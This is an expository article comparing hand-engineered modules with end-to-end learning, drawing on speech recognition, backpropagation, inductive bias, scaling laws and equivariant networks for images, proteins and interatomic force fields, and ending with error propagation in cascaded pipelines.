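# Hand-engineered modules and end-to-end learning as routes to general AI

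## What can be designed and what can be learned

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do things that otherwise call for human perception, language or judgment, such as turning speech into text or steering a car. Engineers can build such a system by writing down how to do the task, or train it by adjusting the numbers inside a program until its outputs match a large set of examples or earn a high score. Most real systems mix the two. The right mix has long been an open question, especially for people who want to build general AI, a single system competent across a very wide range of tasks.

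Speech recognition is a good example because researchers have built recognisers at nearly every point between full hand-engineering and end-to-end learning. A traditional recogniser first converts the sound wave into audio features, a compact set of measurements such as the energy in each frequency band at each moment. It then matches stretches of these features to phonemes, the basic sounds of a language ("cat" has three), and assembles the phonemes into words. Each step is handled by a module, a part of the system with its own task. A module is hand-engineered if people specified its task, and often its inner workings, in advance. Modules that pass their outputs from one to the next form a pipeline, and the form in which one part passes information to another is the interface between them. An interface can be a list of phonemes, which a person can read, or a vector, a row of numbers that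 the receiving network can use but people usually can't interpret.

### One recogniser in four forms

*Speech Recognition by Machine* (Anusuya and Katti, 2010) describes the earliest approach, in which people write the whole recogniser. It assumes that each phoneme has a recognisable acoustic signature. The program measures the sound's spectrum and derives features from it, cuts the signal into stable regions, and attaches one or more phoneme labels to each region. It then looks for a string of words that fits the labels, using a vocabulary and rules of grammar to discard impossible readings. But the same phoneme sounds different from speaker to speaker and changes with the sounds around it. A rule-based recogniser is possible in theory, according to *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, but no such system came near the coverage that large vocabularies and unfamiliar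 speakers demand.

A second form keeps the designed stages and fills some of them with learned parts. The classical design, as Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, lay it out, has four components: feature extraction, an acoustic model, a language model and a search. Given the acoustic evidence A, the search looks for the word sequence W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W).

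The acoustic model supplies the first term, the probability of hearing this sound if someone said these words. The language model supplies the second, the probability of someone saying these words. "Tell Bob" and "till Bob" sound nearly alike, so the choice between them often depends on the second term. Engineers estimate both models from data, but people still choose to use two models, select the set of phonemes, and write the pronunciation dictionary. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that a handcrafted dictionary is open to human error, and a better acoustic model does not correct a wrong entry.

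In the third form, every main part is a neural network, and the networks learn together through joint training, which adjusts several parts at once to reduce the error in the final output. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example, a speech recogniser from Alibaba. Alibaba trained an audio encoder, a network that turns sound into vectors, on a very large body of recordings. It connected the encoder to an existing language model through an adapter, a smaller network that converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model accepts. The encoder stayed frozen for two stages of training. Alibaba then trained the encoder, the adapter and a small set of added weights in the language model on a single objective, the correctness of the output text, so a wrong word in the text could change how the encoder represents sound.

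The fourth form is one network from sound to text. End-to-end learning usually means training a whole system, from raw input to final output, on one objective. A standard example is Listen, Attend and Spell, a recogniser from 2016, which Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) class with the "monolithic" systems in *Phonemes vs. Projectors*. It has no pronunciation dictionary and no separate acoustic and language models. Such a network also has to learn which stretch of sound goes with which letter. This is not trivial in English, where, as Prabhavalkar and colleagues remark, it is unclear which moment of sound could belong to the silent "k" in "knife".

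"End-to-end" is a loose term. Prabhavalkar and colleagues list eight things it can mean, including joint training, training from scratch, and doing without separately obtained knowledge such as a dictionary. Alibaba's recogniser is trained jointly in its later training, but it is not trained from scratch. Li and colleagues describe a move away from single-network recognisers and towards combinations of a speech encoder and a large language model, each trained beforehand on its own kind of data.

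### Two questions, not one

The four forms differ in whether people designed them or a machine learned them, and also in whether they have separate parts. Real recognisers exist for every combination, so the forms do not fit on a single scale from "modular and designed" to "unified and learned".

| | Separate parts | One undivided system |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly designed** | Hearsay-II: independent programs that share guesses through a common database | Harpy: grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation rules merged into one graph |
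| **Mostly learned** | The recogniser of Liu and colleagues: one network from sound to phonemes, another from phonemes to words | Listen, Attend and Spell: one network from sound to text |

The two designed systems came out of Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes one of them in detail. Hearsay-II consisted of about a dozen programs that never called one another directly. One proposed syllables, another looked up words containing those syllables, and a third checked whether a run of words was grammatical. Each wrote its hypotheses, with a credibility rating, on a shared "blackboard", where a new hypothesis could trigger another program. Even this system was partly derived from data. Its developers derived its 98 sound templates from recordings that people had labelled by hand, and a training program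 worked out the syllable rules.

Harpy used the same grammar and first stage of signal processing as Hearsay-II, but its builders compiled nearly everything else into one graph of permitted sound sequences, with 15,000 nodes. Every path through the graph was a legal utterance, and the program searched for the one that best matched the sound. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Harpy got 3% of words wrong on a task with 1,011 words and misunderstood 5% of sentences. Hearsay-II misunderstood 16% with the same grammar in Reddy's account, and about 10% in that of Erman and colleagues, and it ran 2 to 20 times slower. Since the two systems shared so much designed knowledge, a good part of the gap probably comes from how they organised it. Harpy was faster and more accurate but less flexible, because every new kind of knowledge had to fit the format of the graph,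 and the graph grew quickly as the language became richer.

*Modular End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Framework for Acoustic-to-word Model* (2020) describes a learned system with separate parts. Liu, Chen and colleagues wanted to train on plain text, which is far cheaper than transcribed speech but which a single sound-to-text network cannot readily use. They therefore trained one network on recordings to turn sound into phonemes, and another on recordings and large amounts of text to turn phonemes into words. They call the last step "joint training", but it holds the first network fixed while the second adapts, so it is not joint training in the stricter sense, where the final error would also reach the first network.

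A modular system, then, need not be hand-engineered. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) make this point about self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Once engineers have divided a system into meaningful modules, they can train each one or write it by hand, whichever works better. In a system like that of Liu and colleagues, people still choose the division of labour and the interface between modules. That interface consists of phonemes, which are a human idea even when the modules on either side are neural networks.

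The choice of interface can matter a lot. Li and colleagues connected speech encoders to a language model through either phonemes or learned vectors. With 960 hours of English training speech, the results were close. On the easier of two test sets, one encoder had a word error rate of 3.08% with learned vectors and between 2.78% and 3.37% with phonemes, depending on how the phonemes were grouped. With only 20 hours of Tatar, the word error rate was 17.4% with phonemes and 33.6% with learned vectors. The Tatar comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of phonemes, because the encoder in both versions had been trained on phoneme labels in ten languages, including Tatar. Still, we would expect this result if a designed interface saves the system from learning something that people already know.

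### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the final output is. Recognisers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct next piece of text, so the loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Training also needs the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.

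A toy network with two layers and one weight in each is enough to show the method. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight a, giving h. The second multiplies h by a weight b, giving the output y. Let x = 2, a = 1 and b = 3, so that h = 2 and y = 6, and let the correct answer be 9. Taking the squared error as the loss gives (6 − 9)² = 9. Now work backwards:

- The slope of the loss with respect to y is 2 × (6 − 9) = −6.
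- The slope for b is −6 × h = −12.
- The slope with respect to h is −6 × b = −18. This is the error signal that the second layer passes back to the first.
- The slope for a is −18 × x = −36.

Both slopes are negative, so both weights should rise. Raising each by one hundredth of the size of its slope gives b = 3.12 and a = 1.36. The output is now about 8.49, and the loss has dropped from 9 to about 0.26. Backpropagation repeats this calculation for millions or billions of weights on fresh examples. Nobody supplied a correct value for h, so the first layer improved only because the second layer passed the error back. Joint training works the same way across whole modules.

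This explains why Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, defines end-to-end learning as requiring every module to be differentiable. Roughly, a small change in a module's input or weights must produce a small change in its output, so that a slope can be computed. Many natural designs fail this test. Suppose a module passes on only the most probable phoneme, and "p" has a probability of 0.6 and "b" of 0.3. Raising "b" to 0.31 doesn't change the output, so the slope is zero and no error signal reaches the earlier modules. Near a tie, a tiny change can switch the output from one phoneme to the other. Liu and colleagues' first network instead outputs the probabilities of all the phonemes at each moment, which vary smoothly, though they chose this interface to preserve information and did not use it to send errors back. A designed part that comes before the first trainable weight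 need not be differentiable, so a network can take hand-designed audio features as input and still learn as a whole.

Reinforcement learning can train a network even when the measure of success is not differentiable. The system tries things, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* describes an example from speech recognition. Users of a recogniser care about the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the correct transcript. Because it is based on a count, it has no useful slope. So the engineers have the model produce a group of different transcripts of one recording and give each a reward whose main term is 1 minus its word error rate. They subtract the group's average reward from each and divide by the group's standard deviation. If four transcripts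 score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the results are roughly +0.8, +0.8, 0 and −1.6. Training then makes the first two transcripts more probable and the last one less so. This requires only the slope of the probability the network gave to its own output, which can be computed because the network itself is differentiable.

End-to-end learning provides a cruder training signal than training each module separately. When a single number scores a whole transcript, the right and wrong words all get the same signal. The problem is worse when rewards are rare or delayed. Glasmachers considers it far more efficient to train a vision module separately than to train it from the occasional rewards of the agent that uses it.

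### General capability, and what people still decide

A system is more general the more kinds of task it does well, including tasks for which nobody built a dedicated part. Harpy's builders compiled a separate graph for each task. The 15,000-node graph covered questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, and recognising strings of spoken digits, for example, required another. Alibaba's family of recognisers covers 30 languages and 16 Chinese dialects, and its broadest member also describes music and answers questions about sounds. The family is broader than Harpy but still narrow compared with general AI, which would also have to reason, plan and act.

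Some researchers expect general learning methods, given ever more data and computation, to overtake systems built on human knowledge of the task. The best-known text for this view is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Other researchers, including Glasmachers, expect designed structure to remain necessary, because a hard problem that hasn't been divided into parts may take too much data to learn, or training may fail altogether.

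Both camps expect people to design parts of the system. Alibaba's engineers, for example, discarded training recordings when a second recogniser's transcript differed too much from the existing one. They chose the training objective and then corrected it. Speaker labels made up only about 2% of the loss, so the engineers multiplied the weight of those labels by ten. They added separate reward terms for names and keywords, a penalty for invented text, and outside aids such as lists of terms that a user expects to come up. They also designed the architecture, which takes engineered audio features as input. When they rounded the time stamps in the training data to multiples of 80 milliseconds, to match the rate at which the encoder and adapter emit vectors, the model learned faster and made fewer errors.

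Designing a network's architecture gives an engineer less control than writing a program by hand. An engineer may design one block of a network for perception and another for memory, but Glasmachers observes that the design only suggests these roles. Training can divide the work differently, and it is hard to tell from outside whether it has.

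## Assumptions built into a network: less data needed, but a possible limit on accuracy

A network's architecture limits the rules it can represent and makes some of them easier to learn than others. The designer therefore builds in some knowledge of the task before training starts, intentionally or not. This is usually called an inductive bias, meaning an assumption that makes a learner prefer some solutions before it has seen data. The assumption can be as mild as "similar inputs usually have similar outputs" or as strict as a law of physics.

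### Why a learner needs assumptions at all

Examples alone never determine how to treat a case that is not among them. Suppose a program has to label pictures as "cat" or "not cat", and it has not seen three of them. There are eight ways to label those three, and all eight agree with every label the program already has. If the eight are equally likely, any method of guessing, including the best network, gets one and a half right on average, the same as flipping a coin. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, generalizes this result. Averaged over all possible rules linking inputs to labels, every learner has the same error on unseen cases.

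The theorem's average gives every rule equal weight, but under nearly all of those rules, a picture's label has nothing to do with what is in the picture. Real tasks come from a much more orderly set. The theorem therefore implies that a learner which beats chance relies on some assumption that suits the task, but not that general-purpose learning must fail or that each task needs its own hand-built model. It also doesn't show how specific the assumption has to be, and a single broad one might suit a very wide range of tasks.

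To see what an assumption costs and what it buys, it helps to split a model's error in two. Approximation error is the error of the best model that the architecture allows, the part that would remain with unlimited data. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because a limited set of examples doesn't reveal which of the allowed models is best. A stricter assumption leaves fewer models to choose between, which lowers the estimation error. It raises the approximation error only if it rules out the best solution. (In practice there is also a third source of error, since training may stop short of the best model that the data would support.)

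### When more data overturn a design

An invented example shows how the two kinds of error trade off. A model with a slightly wrong assumption built in has an error of 0.05 + D^(−1/2), where D is the number of training examples. The 0.05 is approximation error, which no amount of data removes. A more flexible model has no approximation error but needs more data to learn, with an error of 10 D^(−1/2).

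| Training examples | Slightly wrong assumption | Freer model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.150 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| 32,400 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.010 |

The curves cross where 9 D^(−1/2) = 0.05, so the square root of D is 180 and D is 32,400. Engineers who measure correctly will therefore favour the built-in assumption if they compare the models at 10,000 examples, and the freer model if they compare them at a million.

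If the assumption is exactly true, the 0.05 disappears. The freer model then has ten times the error of the other model for any given number of examples, and needs 100 times as many examples to match it. But the gap between their errors still shrinks, from 0.9 at 100 examples to 0.009 at a million. It can eventually become too small to matter, and the choice may then depend on something else, such as speed.

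These formulas are toy scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or compute (the amount of calculation) grows. For an amount of data D, the error is usually a floor plus a constant times D to a negative power, and the size of that power is called the scaling exponent. Halving the error above the floor takes four times the data if the exponent is 1/2, and sixteen times if it is 1/4. The two toy models have the same exponent but different floors and constants. An assumption could also change the exponent, and then the ratio between the models' errors above their floors would keep growing or shrinking as the data grew. Experiments are needed to find out which of the three numbers a given assumption changes.

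### Symmetry, an assumption that can be exactly true

Physics offers assumptions with no known exceptions at the scale of interest. If someone rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. The general property is equivariance. A function f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in some set, such as all rotations. Transforming the input first gives the same result as transforming the output afterwards. When the output should not change at all, as with the energy, the property is called invariance. Suppose a network predicts a force along the x-axis, and someone then turns the molecule by 90 degrees about the vertical axis. An equivariant network will predict a force of the same strength along the y-axis. An ordinary network may predict something a little weaker, or a few degrees off.

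Engineers can build this property into the network. One method is to give the network only quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the distances between atoms and the angles between bonds. Another is to pass vectors from layer to layer and combine them only in ways that preserve the property, for instance by multiplying a vector by a number computed from distances. Engineers can instead teach the property through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples so that a model learns what should not matter. Here the copies would be molecules in random orientations, with the forces rotated to match.

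Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) explain in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* that an ordinary network starts from virtually all functions, while an equivariant one starts from the much smaller set that obeys the symmetry. If the symmetry is real, this restriction should lower estimation error without raising approximation error. But a common view is that the benefit fades once data and compute are plentiful, because a large ordinary network will have learned the symmetry anyway.

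### Two experiments with growing compute

Brehmer and colleagues tested that view on simulated collisions. Each scene held three to ten solid objects, whose surfaces were made up of about 5,500 small flat faces in total. Given the scene at two moments, a network had to predict the position of every corner of every face at the next. Rotating the scene and the direction of gravity together leaves the physics unchanged, so the symmetry is exact. The experiment compared two transformers, which are networks in which each element of the input can draw on every other through an operation called attention. One was a standard transformer, and the other was an equivariant transformer of similar structure.

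The training budgets ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, and at every budget the equivariant model had roughly half the loss of the standard transformer. The fitted exponents were 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant model, with overlapping margins of error. The symmetry therefore improved the constant but had no clear effect on the exponent, much like the toy example without its floor. The ratio of the fitted losses falls from about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. If extended, the two curves would meet near 10^27 operations, but the exponents are too uncertain for that estimate to be reliable.

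In a second series of runs, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute at 10^18 operations and varied the amount of distinct training data over five orders of magnitude. With little data, the equivariant model did much better than the standard one. Data augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the same data thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model still did better for the same compute.

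The operation counts in this study are idealised. Two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, because the equivariant transformer breaks its work into many small operations that leave the processor partly idle. On the fitted curve, the standard transformer needs about 13 times the compute to halve its loss, so a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the equivariant model's advantage. The "standard" model also had designed assumptions. Both networks' predictions were independent of the order in which the faces were listed, and both moved each object as a rigid whole, a constraint that improved the results substantially.

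Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, obtained a more dramatic result with molecules. A force field, or interatomic potential, takes the positions of a set of atoms and returns their energy and the force on each atom. Chemists use it to simulate how materials and molecules move because it is far faster than the quantum-mechanical calculations it approximates. The researchers trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once. All four pass messages between neighbouring atoms, but they differ in the geometry built into those messages.

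| Network | Geometry built in | Compute exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 0.31 |
| MC-EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.50 |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 0.75 |

In this experiment, the assumption changed the exponent that relates loss to compute. The fitted loss is 0.928 C^(−0.142) for the plain network and 0.703 C^(−0.403) for eSEN, where C is the compute in petaFLOPs (units of 10^15 operations). Halving the loss therefore takes about 130 times the compute for the plain network and less than 6 times for eSEN. The plain network's loss is about 1.3 times that of eSEN at 1 petaFLOP and about 6.4 times at 440 petaFLOPs, which is roughly the compute of the plain network's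 largest run by the study's own formula. Extrapolating to 1,000 petaFLOPs gives a ratio of 8.

Symmetry may not explain all of this. The last three networks in the table all obey rotational symmetry exactly, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. These three networks describe geometry in increasing detail. Within a single architecture, eSEN, raising the maximum order of the directional features from 2 to 4 also raised the exponent. The experiment is better evidence for well-chosen geometric structure in general than for equivariance alone.

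Attempts to teach the plain network the symmetry did not change its compute exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a term to the loss that penalised wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule. This made better use of the data but took six times as much computation per example, and the exponent stayed at about 0.14. In runs that made 100 passes over 1% of the data, augmentation stopped the network from memorising its examples and brought the exponent back to 0.14, but no higher. Averaging predictions over many rotations after training helped only slightly.

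The budgets were small, however. Each run used a single graphics processor, and the largest eSEN had only 3.7 million weights. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) also give reason to treat exponents in this field with care. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, they trained three force fields on between 10,000 and 1.16 million structures, selected from a common pool in ten different ways. Within a single architecture, the data exponent varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2 depending on the selection method. At 10,000 structures, the equivariant network MACE did worse under two of the methods than M3GNet, an invariant network that it normally beats. Across Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's four networks, the data exponent varies by a factor of 2.4, which is not much more. But all four learned from the same pool of molecules, so their ranking is probably more reliable than the exact exponents.

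### Images: two reversals

Until about 2012, leading systems for recognising objects in photographs began with features designed by people. SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, finds distinctive points in an image and describes each by the directions in which brightness changes around it. Lowe designed these descriptions to stay the same when an object appears larger or rotated. A learned classifier then used the descriptions to identify the object. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, won the ImageNet recognition contest. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on designed features.

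AlexNet learned its features, but its design still assumed that a pattern learned in one part of an image is useful everywhere. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position. Each convolutional layer is equivariant to translation, meaning that if the image shifts by a whole number of pixels, the layer's output shifts with it. The vision transformer has much less of this structure built in. It cuts an image into patches and has to learn from examples how patches in different places relate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) and compared it with convolutional networks that needed similar amounts of computation, training both on subsets of a Google collection of about 300 million images. For the models and training method they used, the transformer did much worse with 9 million images and better with 90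 million or more.

Image models can learn a symmetry that is not built into their architecture. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of trained image models in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. Their method transforms an image by a tiny amount, undoes the transformation in the output, and measures how fast the result changes. For a perfectly equivariant model, the result does not change. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture, and trained transformers were often more equivariant to translation than convolutional networks.

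Convolution is supposed to guarantee that when a photograph shifts, the network's internal images shift with it. Gruver and colleagues attribute the failure of this guarantee to aliasing. Convolutional networks shrink their internal images between layers, and fine detail that the coarser grid cannot hold reappears as false coarse patterns, which move by the wrong amount when the photograph moves. The standard nonlinear operations between convolutions cause the same problem because they create new fine detail. The designed assumption therefore held only approximately, and training could bring a network closer to it than the design had.

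### Proteins: the symmetry went first

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids, and Gruver and colleagues list it among the breakthroughs they credit to built-in equivariance. It also relies on a second designed feature, called "triangle updates". The network keeps a vector for every pair of amino acids, and a triangle update revises the vector for a pair i and j using the vectors for the pairs that i and j each form with a third amino acid k. These updates make sense because if i is close to k and k is close to j, then i cannot be far from j. The number of such triangles grows with the cube of the chain's length, so doubling the length requires eight times the computation.

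AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped the equivariance. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and used an ordinary one with data augmentation. They kept a refined form of the pair representation. *SimpleFold* (2025) removes both the pair representation and the triangle updates, and uses general-purpose transformer blocks. Its largest version, with 3 billion weights, is competitive on standard folding tests. One term of its training objective still scores predicted structures in a way specific to proteins.

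Other researchers simplified in the opposite direction. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) describes Pairmixer, a network that keeps one kind of triangle update and removes attention, the general-purpose part. So by late 2025 the field had found that it could do without exact symmetry, but had not agreed on whether it could do without triangle updates. A "competitive" result also falls short of overtaking, which is what happened in vision. It shows that good results no longer require a designed part, but not that the part holds a system back.

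### Force fields in 2026

In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) describe an ongoing debate among researchers who develop force fields over whether to build equivariance, a form of symmetry, into a network or have the network learn it. They note that equivariant networks make better use of small datasets, but that this advantage often disappears in comparisons that account for the extra weights equivariance brings. They also cite an equivariant model with only about 700,000 weights that rivals much larger models on a leading benchmark.

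*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best case for learning the symmetry. Its network, PET, has no built-in rotational symmetry, and the largest version has 730 million weights. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick out stable crystals, PET scored 0.924 on the main combined measure of accuracy, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. Its error on crystal vibrations was 0.119, compared with 0.125 for the next best model, which was equivariant. A smaller PET, trained for three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven sets of small molecules and protein fragments, and lower force errors on five.

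This is hard to reconcile with a simple extension of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves, which would put eSEN far ahead at larger scale. The most likely explanation is that their plain network did not represent unconstrained networks in general well. PET runs a transformer over the links between neighbouring atoms and has been refined for years, whereas a transformer that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fed with raw coordinates, with no built-in notion of neighbourhood, barely learned at all. Networks without rotational symmetry evidently differ from each other as much as they differ from equivariant ones.

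*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a built-in assumption helps less as the dataset grows. The team, from Meta and Berkeley, built a force field called AllScAIP that learns rotational behaviour from data. They then added two optional aids, which encode the angles between bonds and the distances between atoms, and measured how these affected its errors at two dataset sizes. The figures below are for the version with 85 million weights. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and force errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre).

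| Training structures | Version | Energy error | Force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | With both aids | 1.16 | 6.88 |
| 4 million | Without them | 1.25 | 7.55 |
| 102 million | With both aids | 0.67 | 5.10 |
| 102 million | Without them | 0.64 | 5.23 |

With 4 million training structures, removing the aids raised the force error by about 10%. With 102 million, the force error rose by under 3% and the energy error fell slightly. The aids still helped a smaller model, with 35 million weights, at both dataset sizes. The benefit therefore shrank as the data and model grew, which the common view predicts. But the aids only supply extra information and do not force the network to obey a symmetry, and no version of AllScAIP in the comparison was equivariant by design. The result is therefore evidence more about helpful hints than about strict constraints.

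### Why the cases come out differently

The effect of a built-in assumption depends partly on whether it is exactly true. Rotating a molecule never changes its energy, but a "6" turned upside down is a "9", and in most photographs the sky is at the top. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when an assumption fits only loosely, by counting how many additional real images would give the same gain as an augmentation. TrivialAug, which applies a random choice from 14 kinds of distortion along with flips and crops, was worth about 100,000 extra images to a model trained on 50,000. Its value then fell quickly as real images were added, because many of the distorted pictures look unlike real ones. Mirror-image copies, which look like real photographs, were worth less at first, but on the fitted curve they kept helping up to about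 350,000 images.

AllScAIP gives a similar example from physics. Many force fields assume that atoms interact directly only with near neighbours. This is roughly right, but electric charges act over longer distances. Qu and colleagues trained one version that let every atom exchange information with every other, and another limited to neighbours. Without the geometric aids in either version, the limited one's energy error was 38% higher at 4 million structures and 50% higher at 102 million. The slightly false assumption mattered more as the data grew, as the 0.05 does in the toy example.

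Even when a built-in assumption is true, a network without it may be the better choice because it runs faster. Graphics processors work most efficiently on large, uniform multiplications, which geometric operations tend to break up. For a system of 1,000 atoms on one processor, AllScAIP simulates about 4.0 billionths of a second of molecular motion per day without its two aids and 1.1 with them. A chemist may well prefer the faster version at nearly equal accuracy. Bigi and colleagues likewise found that their unconstrained networks offered a very good compromise between speed and accuracy. But the slowdown depends on software as well as mathematics. Creed and colleagues describe new libraries that combine the small operations of equivariant networks into efficient larger ones. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured compute in hours of processor time instead of operations, the more structured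 networks still improved faster.

It also matters whether augmentation can teach the assumption at a reasonable price. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many altered copies of a structure it would take, on the premise that predictions need to be right at a resolution of about 0.1 ångström:

- **Reflection:** 2 versions, the original and its mirror image.
- **Rotation:** about 20,000. An influential neighbour may sit 4 ångströms away, and this is roughly the number of patches of 0.1 by 0.1 ångström on a sphere of that radius.
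- **Translation:** about a million for a repeating crystal cell 10 ångströms wide, and no finite number for a molecule in open space.
- **Reordering the atoms:** 30 factorial, or about 3 × 10^32, for an atom with 30 neighbours.

Twenty thousand is within reach, especially because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. The last two figures are not practical, which is why nearly all current force fields, including PET and AllScAIP, still build in translation and the irrelevance of the atoms' order. The dispute is mostly about rotation, though the phrase "learning the symmetry" tends to hide this. A network can also be taught rotation without augmentation. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes an ordinary transformer whose training objective pushes its internal vectors to change in a regular way when the molecule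 rotates.

Energy conservation is harder to teach through examples, because no simple set of altered copies of the training data would supply it. If a network computes forces as the slope of a predicted energy, the forces conserve energy automatically. Predicting forces directly is two to three times faster but does not guarantee conservation. Bigi and colleagues found that networks that predict forces directly often do worse in simulations than expected from their test errors. They recommend using direct forces mainly in early training, before switching to forces derived from the energy, or alongside energy-derived forces in simulations.

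A learned symmetry is also only approximate, which occasionally matters a great deal. At low temperature, one crystal form of titanium is balanced but unstable, like a pencil on its point. An equivariant network that starts from this form predicts no net force, so the simulated crystal stays as it is. The small asymmetries in PET's predictions disturb the balance, and the crystal changes to a different form. Users can prevent this by imposing the crystal's symmetry during the calculation, which in effect restores the designed assumption after training.

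All these comparisons measure how well a network predicts energies, forces or static properties, but accurate predictions do not guarantee an accurate simulation. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, prove that a force field can have extremely small average errors and still produce a simulation that is almost entirely wrong. Their construction adds a false valley to the energy landscape, in a region so improbable that it hardly affects the average error. A simulation that starts in the valley stays trapped for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. In other constructions the simulation settles into the wrong mixture of states, and under some further assumptions this can happen even with networks that satisfy every rotation and reordering symmetry. The proofs concern worst cases and do not show that any existing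 force field behaves this way. Ananth and Yue also identify a kind of constraint that would rule out the wrong mixture. Roughly, the learned energy must not fall far below the true energy anywhere.

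## Chains of separate stages, and what joint training changes

Engineers also build knowledge into a system when they divide its task into stages, because the division determines what each stage has to work out and what it can pass on. In speech translation, for example, a recogniser transcribes the speech and a translation model translates the transcript. Researchers in this field call such a pipeline a cascade. Voice assistants often use a similar chain of a recogniser, a language model and a synthesiser that reads the reply aloud, and many self-driving cars use one that runs from perception to planning.

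### How a chain loses accuracy

If a chain has five stages, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right about 77% of the time (0.95^5). For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. The chain is still right 95% of the time if all five stages fail on the same inputs, such as the noisiest recordings, but only 75% of the time if no two stages ever fail together. The final output can also survive an early mistake, such as a recogniser dropping a "the". But engineers usually measure a stage on clean input, and it may do much worse on the faulty output of the stage before it. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) describes early speech translators whose parsers could not handle malformed sentences, which made recognition errors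 especially damaging.

*Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) describes an experiment that measured how much translation depends on the recogniser's output by making the intermediate transcripts better or worse and then scoring the translations. The cascade was affected most. A jointly trained model that did not expose the transcript to its translation part was affected much less, though another model that could be trained end to end was still clearly harmed. Adding stages makes error propagation worse. In *Consecutive Decoding for Speech-to-text Translation* (2020), a chain from sound to phonemes to words to a translation lost more to error propagation than a chain without the phoneme stage.

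Sperber and Paulik derive a cascade's losses from the probability it ought to maximise. If X is the speech, T a possible translation and S a possible transcript, then

P(T | X) = Σ_S P(T | S, X) × P(S | X),

where the sum runs over every possible transcript. A simple cascade departs from this formula in three ways. It drops X from the first factor, so the translation model receives the words but not the sound. It keeps only one term of the sum, the recogniser's best guess. And it takes the two factors from models that engineers trained separately, often on unpunctuated speech in one case and edited writing in the other.

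Dropping the sound matters when the words alone are ambiguous. An English speaker who says "this is my niece, Lucy" may be introducing Lucy or talking to her, and the intonation shows which. Japanese needs a different sentence for each meaning, but the transcript is the same. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, expresses the loss as

I(audio; answer) − I(transcript; answer),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The difference should be close to zero for sorting news items by topic, and larger for detecting sarcasm.

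Engineers sometimes discard information on purpose. Ng (2018) points out in *Machine Learning Yearning* that standard audio features leave out properties such as the speaker's pitch. Such features, like phonemes and other built-in assumptions, help a speech recogniser when data are scarce but can limit its performance when data are plentiful.

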